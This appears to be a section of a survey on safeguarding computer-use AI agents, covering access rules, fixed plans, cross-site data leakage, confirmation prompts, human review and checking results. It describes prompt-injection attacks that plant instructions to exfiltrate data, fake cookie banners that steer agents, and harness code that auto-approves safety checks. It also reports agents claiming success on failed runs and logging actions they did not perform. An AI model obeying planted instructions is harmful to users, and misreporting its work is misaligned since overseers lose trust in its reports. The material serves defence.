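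The test assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on GitLab, but 12 scripts attempted other actions, such as deleting projects or stealing access tokens. The extension blocked all 12. It increased page-loading times by 7 to 15 per cent, depending on the size of the map.

All 12 attacks needed an action that the rules didn't permit. The extension would not have stopped an agent from putting a secret in the comment it was allowed to write. If the map omits an action, the extension adds no protection. The extension also can't read WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

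A model chooses which of the site's ready-made rules fit the user's task, and it can choose wrongly. On shopping tasks that included a limit, Claude Opus 4.5 got both the rules and their values right in 31 of 32 cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in 27. The user sees the chosen rules and values before the agent starts and can correct them. Because the model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the rules, a web page can't influence its choice.

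### Rules on named controls

Desktop programs often work without sending a network request, so the rule has to apply to the control itself. Because a control's label can be misleading, *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces each control to the function it runs when pressed. A model and a code-analysis program do this during development. The model then drafts rules for each function, which the developers can review. For example, deleting a file might require a matching path if the user named the file, or a backup if the user asked for a general clean-up.

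Writing the rules in advance keeps them consistent. When a model wrote rules for the same function several times at its lowest randomness setting, the rules' average similarity was only 0.76 out of 1.

A service in the operating system enforces the finished rules. It blocked more than 99 per cent of attacks, added 6.8 per cent to running time and lowered task completion by 9.3 per cent. These figures combine tests of agents that use command lines, programming interfaces and phone screens, so they don't show how well the method works for clicks alone.

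A click can still miss the control that the rule approved. Where the application allows it, the harness can avoid this by pressing the named button through the accessibility interface instead of clicking on a point, as *Tactile* describes. But the name alone may not identify the same button a moment later. *Hybrid Computer Use* describes a harness that keeps its own reference to each target and looks it up again among the live controls before every action.

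### Conditions from the user's request

Developers can't know in advance which restaurant a user will want. VeriSafe Agent, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) present in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, writes new conditions for each request. Suppose the user asks the agent to reserve restaurant R before 7 pm today, and to do nothing if no table is free. The condition for pressing the final button is

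$$\text{name} = R \ \wedge\ \text{date} = \text{today} \ \wedge\ \text{time} < 19{:}00 \ \wedge\ \text{available} \ \rightarrow\ \text{Reserve},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The check works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the request into conditions. Another model turns them back into English, and a third compares the result with the original request.
2. When the agent proposes a click, code inside the app reports what the click would change, such as the name of the selected restaurant.
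3. An ordinary program tests the conditions against this report.
4. If a condition for a critical action fails, the program blocks the action and tells the agent which condition it was.

The test used 300 instructions for 18 phone apps. Half the instructions matched a recorded run, and the other half had a detail changed so that the run was wrong. The best version, which reused conditions from earlier successes, missed one of the 150 wrong runs and flagged four of the 150 correct ones. The researchers didn't have the apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand to stand in for the developers' reports. The system would probably make more errors on a real app with incomplete reports.

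The feedback also helped the agent, which completed 10 of 25 difficult tasks alone and 23 with the best version. The models run mainly at the start, so checking a longer task takes hardly any more computation, whereas a critic adds a model call to every step.

Two design choices would need changing for payments. First, the agent itself marks which actions are critical. For any other action, a failed condition produces only a warning, and the action goes ahead if the agent repeats it. An agent that forgot to mark "Reserve" as critical could therefore take that action on its second attempt, despite the failed condition. The operator or the app's developer should mark commit actions instead. Second, the program accepts text that is similar in meaning, so "Jan 01" matches "January 1st". This is convenient for dates, but two payees with similar names could also match.

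| What the rule applies to | What translates the click | Who supplies the translation | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network requests | A map from requests to named actions | The site's developers or an administrator | Misuse of a permitted action, or a request missing from the map |
| Named controls | The function behind each control | Developers with access to the code | A control with a missing or misleading entry |
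| Conditions from the user's request | The app's report of what the click would change | The app's developers, and a model that writes the conditions | Anything the model left out of the conditions |

For a remote desktop, the operator would have to install any of these checks on the remote machine. On older systems that nobody can modify, the fixed rules left are mostly the limits on accounts, files and money.

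### Plans fixed before the agent sees the screen

Another approach restricts when the agent may make decisions. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, divide the work between two models. A planner reads only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before it receives any screen content. As the program runs, a second model looks at the screen and answers questions in the program, such as "Is a cookie banner visible?" or "Where is the search box?" Ordinary software runs the program and uses the answers to choose between branches the planner has already written.

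The planner has no access to the screen, so its plans have to cover many possibilities. An average plan has 213 lines, 41 function calls and 40 branches, and about half of it never runs.

This guarantees that no text on the screen can add an action to the plan. If the plan contains no step that sends an email, a planted instruction to send one has no effect. A person can also read the plan before it runs.

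Agents complete far fewer tasks with this protection. Foerster and colleagues tested it on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. With the protection, the agent completed 31 of them (28 per cent) in a single attempt and 62 (57 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the higher rate in practice would require some way to recognise the successful attempt. On a real computer, the failed attempts may also have sent messages or changed files.

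The small agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost much less, scoring about 22 per cent in a single attempt across all the OSWorld tasks with the protection and 24.4 per cent without it. Foerster and colleagues found that results depended mainly on the planner, so a better plan may make up for much of what a weak agent loses by not reacting to the screen.

Some tasks don't suit the method at all. If a user wants to install a program by following instructions in a forum post, the planner can't write the steps without reading the post.

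An attacker can also manipulate the second model's answers, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Nearly every plan for a website includes a step to close cookie banners, so they drew a fake one inside an ad. The second model identified it as a cookie banner, the program clicked it as planned, and the browser opened the attacker's site. Comparing the picture with the DOM stopped the attack for one ad format but not another. A check by another vision model also failed against an ad with altered pixels.

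An attacker using branch steering can trigger only actions already in the plan, so misdirecting a transfer is harder than misdirecting a click on a banner. But if the plan is to read an account number from an invoice and pay that account, a false number would redirect the payment even though the agent follows the plan exactly. A list of permitted sites would have stopped the visit to the attacker's site, and a list of permitted payees would stop the false payment.

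### Carrying data from one site to another

An agent can also do harm by using permitted actions to move information. A browser's same-origin policy normally stops code on one site from reading pages that belong to another, but an agent that reads both pages can copy the data itself.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. In one attack, a malicious page displays another site in a frame, and the user asks the agent for a summary. The page contains instructions for the agent to include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form, which sends it to the attacker. Bank websites usually block other sites from framing them, but the attack also works in reverse, when a malicious advertisement in a frame collects data from the page around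 it.

The agents in ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet could all read frames from other sites and type into pages. The researchers carried out the whole attack only on Atlas, in both directions. The other three browsers met the attack's preconditions, but their models didn't follow the simple planted instructions in the test. The researchers conclude on their own web page that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted instructions.

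All seven products could see pages as the signed-in user sees them, though Atlas's Agent Mode could do so only with a setting turned on. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the screen displayed as dots. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer because they couldn't type into pages, but this restriction also makes them much less useful. These products change quickly, so an operator should repeat the test on the current version.

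Google uses what it calls Origin Sets to limit which sites Chrome's agent may interact with. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPGuard, which tracks data instead. It labels everything the agent reads with its site of origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different site. In the paper's tests, this removed every violation and added 2 to 6 per cent to running time.

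However, many ordinary tasks need to move data between sites, and an agent can also leak data within one site, for example by posting private account details in a public comment. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels individual parts of a page. The site's operator marks which text comes from strangers and which sites may receive private data. The harness replaces the strangers' text with placeholders before the agent reads the page, so a shop's customer reviews appear only as "[var_2]".

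The agent can ask to see the hidden text. Once it has read something from a stranger, every click on a site where the user may have an account needs the user's approval. The harness treats each of these clicks as if it might send money, so it doesn't have to work out which buttons do.

Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard and SPIDES with 56 attacks, and let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read the attacker's text. Between 53 and 73 per cent of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. With SPIDES, agents completed 67 to 86 per cent of 56 harmless tasks.

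SPIDES works from the accessibility tree and can't protect an agent that receives only screenshots. It also does little about the agent's own mistakes. As long as the agent hasn't read any untrusted text, the rules let it send private data to any site, on the assumption that no attacker influenced the decision. SPIDES prompted the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The tests assumed a user who never approves an unsafe request.

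## Asking a person to confirm or take over

SPIDES relies on users to refuse unsafe requests, but people often approve them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of an agent's unsafe requests. Confirmation can also fail because nothing triggers the prompt.

### What current tools ask for

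Google's tool has an internal safety system that can mark a proposed action as allowed, in need of confirmation, or blocked. Its policies cover seven areas: payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, consent banners and legal terms. Developers can switch some of these policies off. For example, they can switch off the policy on file changes for an agent that archives old logs. The model may still request confirmation in some cases.

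The harness receives only a label and a short explanation, so its developer has to build the prompt that the user sees. Google's sample code for this prompt prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer, so a developer who copies it unchanged gets an agent that confirms its own actions. The sample in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* does wait for a yes or no. The same guide says that the terms of service forbid developers from bypassing a request for confirmation, but a harness can still do so.

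OpenAI's pending safety checks, such as the warning about planted instructions, also depend on the harness, which has to acknowledge them. Steel, a company that hosts browsers for agents, publishes a guide called *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, whose starter code acknowledges every check automatically. Steel tells developers to change this setting in production and have a person approve each check. The acknowledgement in OpenAI's interface includes the check's ID, type and message but not who approved it, so an automatic acknowledgement looks the same as one a person approved. Operators therefore need their own log of who approved each action and what that person saw.

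OpenAI also publishes guidance on which actions need a person. It has three levels.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The final step of changing a password, or bypassing a browser's security warning |
| The user confirms each time | Payments, messages, deletions, changes to sharing settings, new software, CAPTCHAs |
| The original request can be enough | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files, sending sensitive data for a purpose the user approved |

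Google's sample instructions are stricter in places, requiring the model to ask before it logs in to any account or downloads a file. When Anthropic released computer use in 2024, it advised developers to have a person confirm consequential decisions and anything that requires consent, such as accepting cookies or terms of service. Because these lists differ so much, an operator that changes vendors should check which confirmation prompts its users will still get.

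OpenAI tells developers to enforce these rules in their own software, because "The model's request to act is not user permission." Relying on the model to ask is also risky because it may not recognise the problem. In *SEAM*, one model always reached the page with the decisive fact before deciding, but 39 to 87 per cent of its runs still ended in the harmful confirmation, depending on where the fact appeared. A harness programmed to recognise the buttons that commit an action can prompt the user whether or not the model detects a problem.

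One approval can also cover many actions. OpenAI's sample code for agents that write programs prints each script and asks the person to type "yes", which approves every click in the script. Codex, an OpenAI coding product that can also operate desktop programs, asks for permission before using each application and offers an "Always allow" option. Someone who chooses that option for a mail program approves both reading and sending mail, although OpenAI says Codex may ask again before a sensitive action.

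### Operator's confirmations and watch mode

The January 2025 system card for Operator has some of the few published figures on how often an agent asks the user when it should. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. The user could easily have reversed eight of them. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

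In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the model with its safeguards in place requested confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent.

That estimate looks optimistic. If $r$ is the share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt and $c$ the share of those that the person refuses, the share of harmful actions stopped is

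$$r \times c.$$

With $r = 0.92$, a 90 per cent reduction requires users to catch about 98 per cent of the mistakes they see. The volunteers with an ordinary prompt caught 45 per cent, which would give a reduction of about 41 per cent. This isn't an estimate for Operator, because the two studies involved different mistakes, but it shows how much the reduction depends on users catching the mistakes they are shown.

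Operator had a watch mode for sites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email services. In this mode, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume it when they returned. Operator also handed control back to the user to enter passwords. It refused some tasks, including banking transactions, and in a synthetic test it refused 94 per cent of such tasks.

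Current guidance gives agents more freedom. OpenAI now lets the user's original request authorise a login, but reserves the last step of a password change for the user. Google has the user take over for cookie banners and suggests that developers add a function the model can use to hand over control. In OpenAI's booking demonstration, the user can watch the agent fill in a reservation, and can take control, give it back or stop the run. The user must approve the submission.

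Watch mode can ensure that someone is at the screen, but it can't detect whether they are reading it. It also removes much of the benefit of delegating. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets users edit the agent's plan, approve its actions and take over the browser. Because the agent was slow, most of the 12 participants wanted to leave it running and review its work later.

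### What a useful prompt shows

Suppose an agent has filled in a bank transfer and is about to click at (648, 108). If the prompt shows only a raw screenshot and the question "Continue?", the user has to find the button, read every field and remember where the account number came from. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes users as essentially guessing when a prompt such as "Allow this action?" gives no context. A better prompt for the same click might contain the following:

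| Part of the prompt | Example | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Pay the March invoice from Northfield" | The original instruction, word for word |
| The action | Send a bank transfer | The operator's list of commit actions |
| The control | Button "Confirm transfer" | The look-up at the click point |
| The values | $1,840 to Northfield, account ending 4417 | The form's fields, read just before the prompt |
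| Their source | Amount from the invoice; account number from an email that arrived today | The log of what the agent read and typed |
| Whether the user can undo it | No | The operator's list |

In this payment, the button, the payee's name and the amount are all as expected, but the user should stop because the account number came from an email that anyone could have sent.

Hossain and colleagues designed their prompt for this kind of problem. In their example, the user wants an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable. The prompt quotes the user's restriction, states that the attachment contains raw rows, and links to the recorded steps that show this. These facts come from a monitor that records the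 agent's actions and does not use the agent's own account of them.

To know what a file contains, the monitor tracks its ancestry. When the agent writes a file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the new file inherits the sources of all of them:

$$L(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} L(z_i),$$

where $L(z)$ is the set of sources behind $z$. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps a sensitive source on the list even if the agent may not have copied anything from it. It works for an agent that calls named functions on files. For an agent that works from screenshots, anything it has seen could have influenced what it types, so after an hour nearly every page it visited would be on the list. A more practical approach would be to search the earlier screens for the exact account number and show the user the first place it appeared. That would fail for a value the agent had calculated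 or made up, but a prompt that says "source not found" would still be a useful warning.

A yes-or-no label is often too crude to describe whether the user can undo an action. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into three groups. The user can fully undo a reversible action, such as ticking a box in an unsent form. The effect of a compensatable action can be counteracted by a second action, such as sending a correction after a mistaken message. Irreversible actions include completing a payment and deleting an archive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing in permission prompts whether the user can undo an action and asking for additional confirmation when recovery is difficult.

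The prompt should offer more than "yes" and "no". When Magentic-UI requested approval, some participants wanted to suggest a different action. If the user changes an amount, or the form changes while the prompt is open, the approval no longer applies and the harness should request approval again.

### How many bad requests people catch

Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces to measure the effect of the prompt's content. Each person decided on six safe and six unsafe requests involving email, documents or purchasing.

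| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two rows is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface, so a single sentence about the consequence may not explain a long chain of steps.

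The volunteers were reviewing someone else's task, and the first two prompts didn't show the user's restriction. People who had written the instruction themselves might do better. But half of the requests in the study were unsafe, while most are harmless in ordinary use, and a person who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row may read the next one less carefully.

Even the best prompt let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The monitor behind it detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in a separate test. When it could block actions by itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The harness should therefore block any action it can recognise as a violation and involve the person only in cases that software can't decide.

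### People reviewing a computer-use agent

In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could watch the browser live, read a log and look at screenshots, but they still missed errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Another participant believed a log entry recording that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

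The participants worked at a large technology company and knew about agents, so inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason. The log was long and repetitive, and many of them checked it only if the final answer looked odd. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The team then tried three shorter summaries of finished runs. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text whose claims linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs and only 12 people took part, so the exact figures mean little. But several participants explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent opened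 the right page and then the price list without showing that it read the wrong row.

The researchers wrote the requirements list from the agent's log and ticked off any requirement that the log recorded as met, even if the agent hadn't met it. A prompt built from the log would repeat the agent's mistakes, so the harness should fill the prompt with values it reads directly from the screen or the application.

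In a third study, again with 12 people, a new interface based on the list helped participants find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the original interface. An operator who judged the new interface by speed or by users' confidence would think it had improved supervision.

### Editing the plan or the result

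A system can also let people change the agent's plan. *Plover* (2026) keeps the plan on screen as a list that the user can edit during the run. If a step fails, the user can repair it without restarting the run. Yang and colleagues report that Plover's first author intervened in 26 failed runs and improved 23 of them. This is an upper bound, since few users will know Plover as well as the person who built it.

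A user who can edit a plan may still not read it carefully. *Waypoint* (2026), which concerns coding agents, notes that a list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. It also cites interviews with developers who sometimes assumed that the agent had followed the approved plan, to avoid reviewing the code. A plan also lacks details that the agent finds only later. "Pay the invoice" is a reasonable step to approve before a run, but it doesn't include the account number, so the harness still has to ask before the transfer.

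TaskVM, a system by Yang and colleagues, lets the user edit the intended result. It shows the value the user wants beside the value now on screen, along with any records that must stay as they are. If the user postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking shouldn't. The agent makes the changes by clicking and typing, and a separate model call checks new screenshots. On 36 test tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for the same model working directly, and took about 2.2 times as long.

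In a user study, 37 people supervised recorded runs with TaskVM and with a chat window. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust averaged 5.5 with TaskVM and 4.4 with chat, and their sense of being able to correct the agent averaged 5.6 with TaskVM and 4.6 with chat. Eleven people undid steps with TaskVM, and two did so through chat.

Their interventions didn't succeed more often, though. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither, and nobody with both. If the two results had been independent, about nine people would have succeeded with both. Something other than the interface, perhaps which task each person received, seems to have decided the outcome, so the tie is weak evidence that the interfaces work equally well. The study does show that people can feel much more in control without achieving measurably more.

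### Whether frequent prompts lead to automatic approval

Critics of step-by-step approval argue that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Much of the evidence comes from agents that run commands or call functions, including coding agents, rather than agents that click on screens. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which studied permission prompts for function calls, only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

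These figures show that people switch prompts off, but they don't measure how often people wrongly approve one. The first study is small and relies on self-reports, and incident reports leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong. A high approval rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since most requests from a good agent deserve approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than from greater trust in the agent.

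Fatigue only partly explains why people approve unsafe requests. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers made 12 decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, and those shown the shortest prompt still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. That prompt left out facts they needed, and showing it less often would not have supplied them.

Supporters of confirmation reply that the harness should ask less often and at better moments. OpenAI advises letting the agent finish the safe preparation and ask immediately before the risky action, or before typing sensitive data. One prompt can cover several risky actions that are about to happen, but not later steps that are still unclear. Magentic-UI's users also preferred to get several questions in one interruption. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents choose reversible methods where the task allows, such as saving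 a draft or using the recycle bin, which means fewer actions need a prompt.

The product $r \times c$ from Operator's figures shows when a harness can stop more harm by asking less often. A harness that prompts before every harmful action stops 45 per cent of them if people catch only 45 per cent of those they are shown. With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, people catch about 76 per cent. A selective harness using that prompt stops more harm if it prompts for more than about 59 per cent of harmful actions, since $0.59 \times 0.76 \approx 0.45$.

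Whatever selects those actions will miss some. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative commercial agents offer to asking the user is often a model that reviews actions automatically, and users may have little control over it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a mode. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. The studies above don't establish that fewer prompts make people read more carefully. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same prompts at different frequencies.

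An operator can measure $c$ for its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a request. It also recommends mixing in some deliberately wrong requests, which the system blocks if the reviewer approves them. Such tests are useful partly because people are poor judges of their own attention. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users often recognised lapses in their oversight only afterwards. The test needs a fair number of wrong requests, because a reviewer who catches all of 30 could still have a miss rate of up to about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

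## Checking what the action did

After a reviewer approves the transfer, the harness clicks "Confirm transfer" and tells the model that the click succeeded. That reply is often weak evidence that the transfer went through. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness from Huawei's openJiuwen team in which a success mark means only that the input reached the stated position in the stated window. If the harness can't bring that window to the front, it sends nothing and reports a failure. It takes a new screenshot of the window 0.8 seconds after each successful input, because only the result can show whether the input did what the agent wanted.

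### Comparing the screens before and after

The easiest evidence to collect is a pair of screenshots taken before and after an action. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that stores both, along with the action, its timing and any error message. EchoPath saves a run as a reusable procedure only if the finished result passes a separate check, even when every click went through. A saved procedure can still fail when it is reused, so each new run needs its own check. When one agent repeated 159 stored procedures on a screen with a lower resolution, 14 of the tasks failed.

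Qian (2026), in *VisCritic*, trained a model to compare the two screenshots. It works in four steps:

1. The same image network converts small patches of both screenshots into lists of numbers that describe their content.
2. The model subtracts the lists. For patch $i$, with description $F_i$, the size of the change is $M_i = \lVert F_i^{\text{after}} - F_i^{\text{before}} \rVert$.
3. It combines the differences, giving the most weight to the patches that changed most.
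4. It compares the result with the action and the user's task, and returns a probability of success, a progress score and one of five outcomes: success, no effect, wrong target, page error or timeout.

If the agent meant to click "Order" but clicked "Share", an unexpected pop-up appears, and the model should output "wrong target". Qian compared this method with two simpler ones. The table gives the F1 scores of all three on phone and web tasks.

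| Basis for the judgement | Small visual changes | Changes of page or content | Actions with no effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text describing the expected change | 58.3 | 74.1 | 62.7 | 66.2 |
| Raw difference between pixels | 71.6 | 63.8 | 78.4 | 70.5 |
| VisCritic | 84.3 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

Text descriptions did worst on changes that are easy to see but hard to describe, such as a button being highlighted. Raw pixels did worst when a whole page changed, because almost any new page produces a large difference. VisCritic takes only 0.066 seconds per step on a data-centre processor. Its weaknesses include animations, advertisements, content that loads late and small changes in text, such as a counter going from 3 to 4. A supervisor would need to detect that change if the counter showed the quantity in an order.

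A wrong verdict can also cause harm if the harness acts on it automatically. On a set of phone tasks, VisCritic recognised 83.4 per cent of the successful actions and misjudged about one in six as failures. Repeating a click that opens a menu usually wastes only a few seconds, but repeating a payment may pay the bill twice. When a commit action such as a payment appears to have failed, the harness should look up the result before it lets the agent try again.

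### How often the judges agree with people

Bu and colleagues used a similar judge, a general vision model that receives the two screenshots and the action. It agreed with human experts on 90.6 per cent of 200 sampled steps, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be roughly 86 to 94 per cent. The judge assessed only whether the action had produced the result the agent expected, so an agent that means to type the wrong amount and types it correctly would pass.

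Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, ask whether each action worked as intended and whether it helped with the task. An action can be both "completed" and "harmful". Whether an action helped may only become clear several steps later, so their judge divides a finished run into groups of steps that pursue the same subgoal and evaluates each step within its group.

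The judge correctly assessed 81.2 per cent of the actions in CUARewardBench, a set of OSWorld runs in which people have labelled important actions as good or bad. GPT-5 with the benchmark's own instructions scored 77.7 per cent. The judge's accuracy fell to 73.4 per cent when it was given fixed windows of five screenshots instead of the groups. The method requires later steps, so it is better suited to reviewing a finished run than to deciding whether to let the agent continue.

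The judge was wrong about 65 actions, and the team sorted these errors by cause.

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of application knowledge | 27 (41.5%) | Treats the password manager as the right place when the task needs the cookie settings |
| Misread screen or interaction | 15 (23.1%) | Takes 3/1/2024 to be later than 12/1/2024 |
| Missed requirement in the instruction | 12 (18.5%) | Ignores the folder or time range that the user specified |
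| Too much credit for a subgoal | 11 (16.9%) | Rewards resizing one layer when the task is to resize the whole image |

The published rates imply that 44 of the 65 were bad actions that the judge approved, and the other 21 were good actions that it rejected. The wrong approvals are more worrying for a supervisor. The largest cause of error was that the judge lacked information about the application, such as which menu holds a setting, and sharper or more frequent screenshots wouldn't supply it. An operator could give the judge written notes on the application, though Shang and colleagues didn't test this.

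CUAStepBench is harder because people labelled every step, so the judge has to find the errors among many unremarkable steps. The same judge found 57.0 per cent of the errors here, and only 30.9 per cent of its flags were correct. Its F1 score of 40.1 was still the best in the comparison. Most of the competing judges used small models, so current frontier models might do better. But an operator who sees a judge reach about 90 per cent agreement on sampled steps shouldn't expect it to find the few bad steps in a long log as reliably.

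### When the screenshot doesn't contain the answer

A better judge might have avoided any of these errors using the same screenshots. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, argues that screenshots sometimes don't contain enough information for any judge to tell whether the action succeeded. Suppose the user wants an email moved to a particular folder, and the final screenshot shows only the inbox. If the inbox looks the same whichever folder the email went to, no judge can tell from that screenshot whether the agent chose the right one.

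Let $Y$ be 1 if the task is really complete and 0 if it isn't, $O$ the screenshot, and $S$ the state of the visible window. Abrich's condition is

$$I(Y; O \mid S) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means that once the visible state is known, the screenshot says nothing more about whether the task is complete. For any judge that sees only this screenshot, it follows that

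$$P(\text{pass and } Y = 0 \mid S) = P(\text{pass} \mid S) \times P(Y = 0 \mid S).$$

Suppose 100 runs end on identical screens and 10 of them failed. A judge that sees only those screens and passes 60 of the runs will pass about six of the failures. It can pass fewer failures only by also passing fewer successful runs. The same limit applies if the fact that determines success is in an unopened tab or a configuration file.

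The argument is nearly true by definition, because it assumes that the screen doesn't show the fact that determines whether the action succeeded. It doesn't show how often this happens. To find out, Abrich tested a small vision model on 120 desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 57 of which had failed although the agent reported success. Given only the last screenshot, the model scored 0.523, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the model rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one.

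In a second test, with 160 runs in four applications that the model hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.627 before additional training and 0.79 after training on pairs of screenshots from the start and end of each run. Most of the gain was in GIMP, an image editor, where the score rose from 0.50 to 0.91. Edits to an image are easy to see when the original is next to it. With the threshold adjusted for each session, the model caught 52 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the successful runs. About 45 per cent of the failures involved files, mail folders or settings that the screenshots didn't show.

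The score of 0.523 reflects the limits of the small model as much as those of screenshots. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the task and final screenshot from each of 361 runs on similar tasks, and it classified 73.8 per cent of the runs correctly. Calling every run a success would have been right about two thirds of the time. A final screenshot therefore contains some evidence in many tasks, but a stronger model can't recover facts that are missing from it.

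### Reading back the saved result

The remedy is to check the result somewhere else. Abrich ranks the places to check, from the confirmation on the same screen up to the database or file itself. Suppose an agent has entered invoice 2207 from Northfield, for $1,840, in a company's accounting system.

| Evidence | Check for the invoice | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same screen | The form has closed without an error, and the page shows "Invoice 2207 saved" | The page may show the message although the server didn't store the invoice |
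| The reopened record | A search for 2207 opens an invoice from Northfield for $1,840 | The session may be showing a draft or a stored copy of the page |
| A separate session | A second, read-only login finds the same invoice | The page may hide a field, or the search may show only one of two copies |
| The database or file | There is exactly one new row, with the right supplier and amount | The saved amount may differ from the one on the original invoice |

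A read-back shows what the agent saved, but not whether it was right to save it. To find a misread amount, someone has to compare the record with the original document. On 12 medical tasks, Abrich's system could check that a note or an order existed, but not whether the clinical judgement behind it was sound. It left all 12 tasks marked as unverified.

The harness should search for the invoice by number, since the newest entry in a list may be somebody else's. It has to compare whole values, or it will find "$500" inside "$5000", and it should ignore hidden text on the page. Some forms resubmit their data when reloaded, so for those the harness should first check the confirmation on the same screen. If the result is in another part of the application, the harness has to go there. In one test on hospital administration tasks, Abrich's system held up five successful runs because it reloaded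 only one tab when the runs involved several.

Applications sometimes change what the agent enters. A newer version of Vikunja, a task manager, silently removed date words from task titles. A check of the agent's typing could have passed even though the saved title was missing words. Documents raise a similar problem because the screen shows only the program's rendering of the file. The openJiuwen team gives its agent a tool that reads fonts, number formats and cell values from the saved file.

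Some direct evidence suggests that reading results back works. On 16 tasks in business software, Abrich's system marked 13 runs as verified and three as unverified, and the benchmark's own grader passed all 13 and failed all three. For two of the 13, the system relied on the server's reply to the save request rather than on the interface. The evidence for quicker checks after every action is weaker. On 49 tasks, the openJiuwen agent lost two points when the team removed the success marks, the new window pictures and the check that the right window was in front. The team couldn't trace either loss to a missing check.

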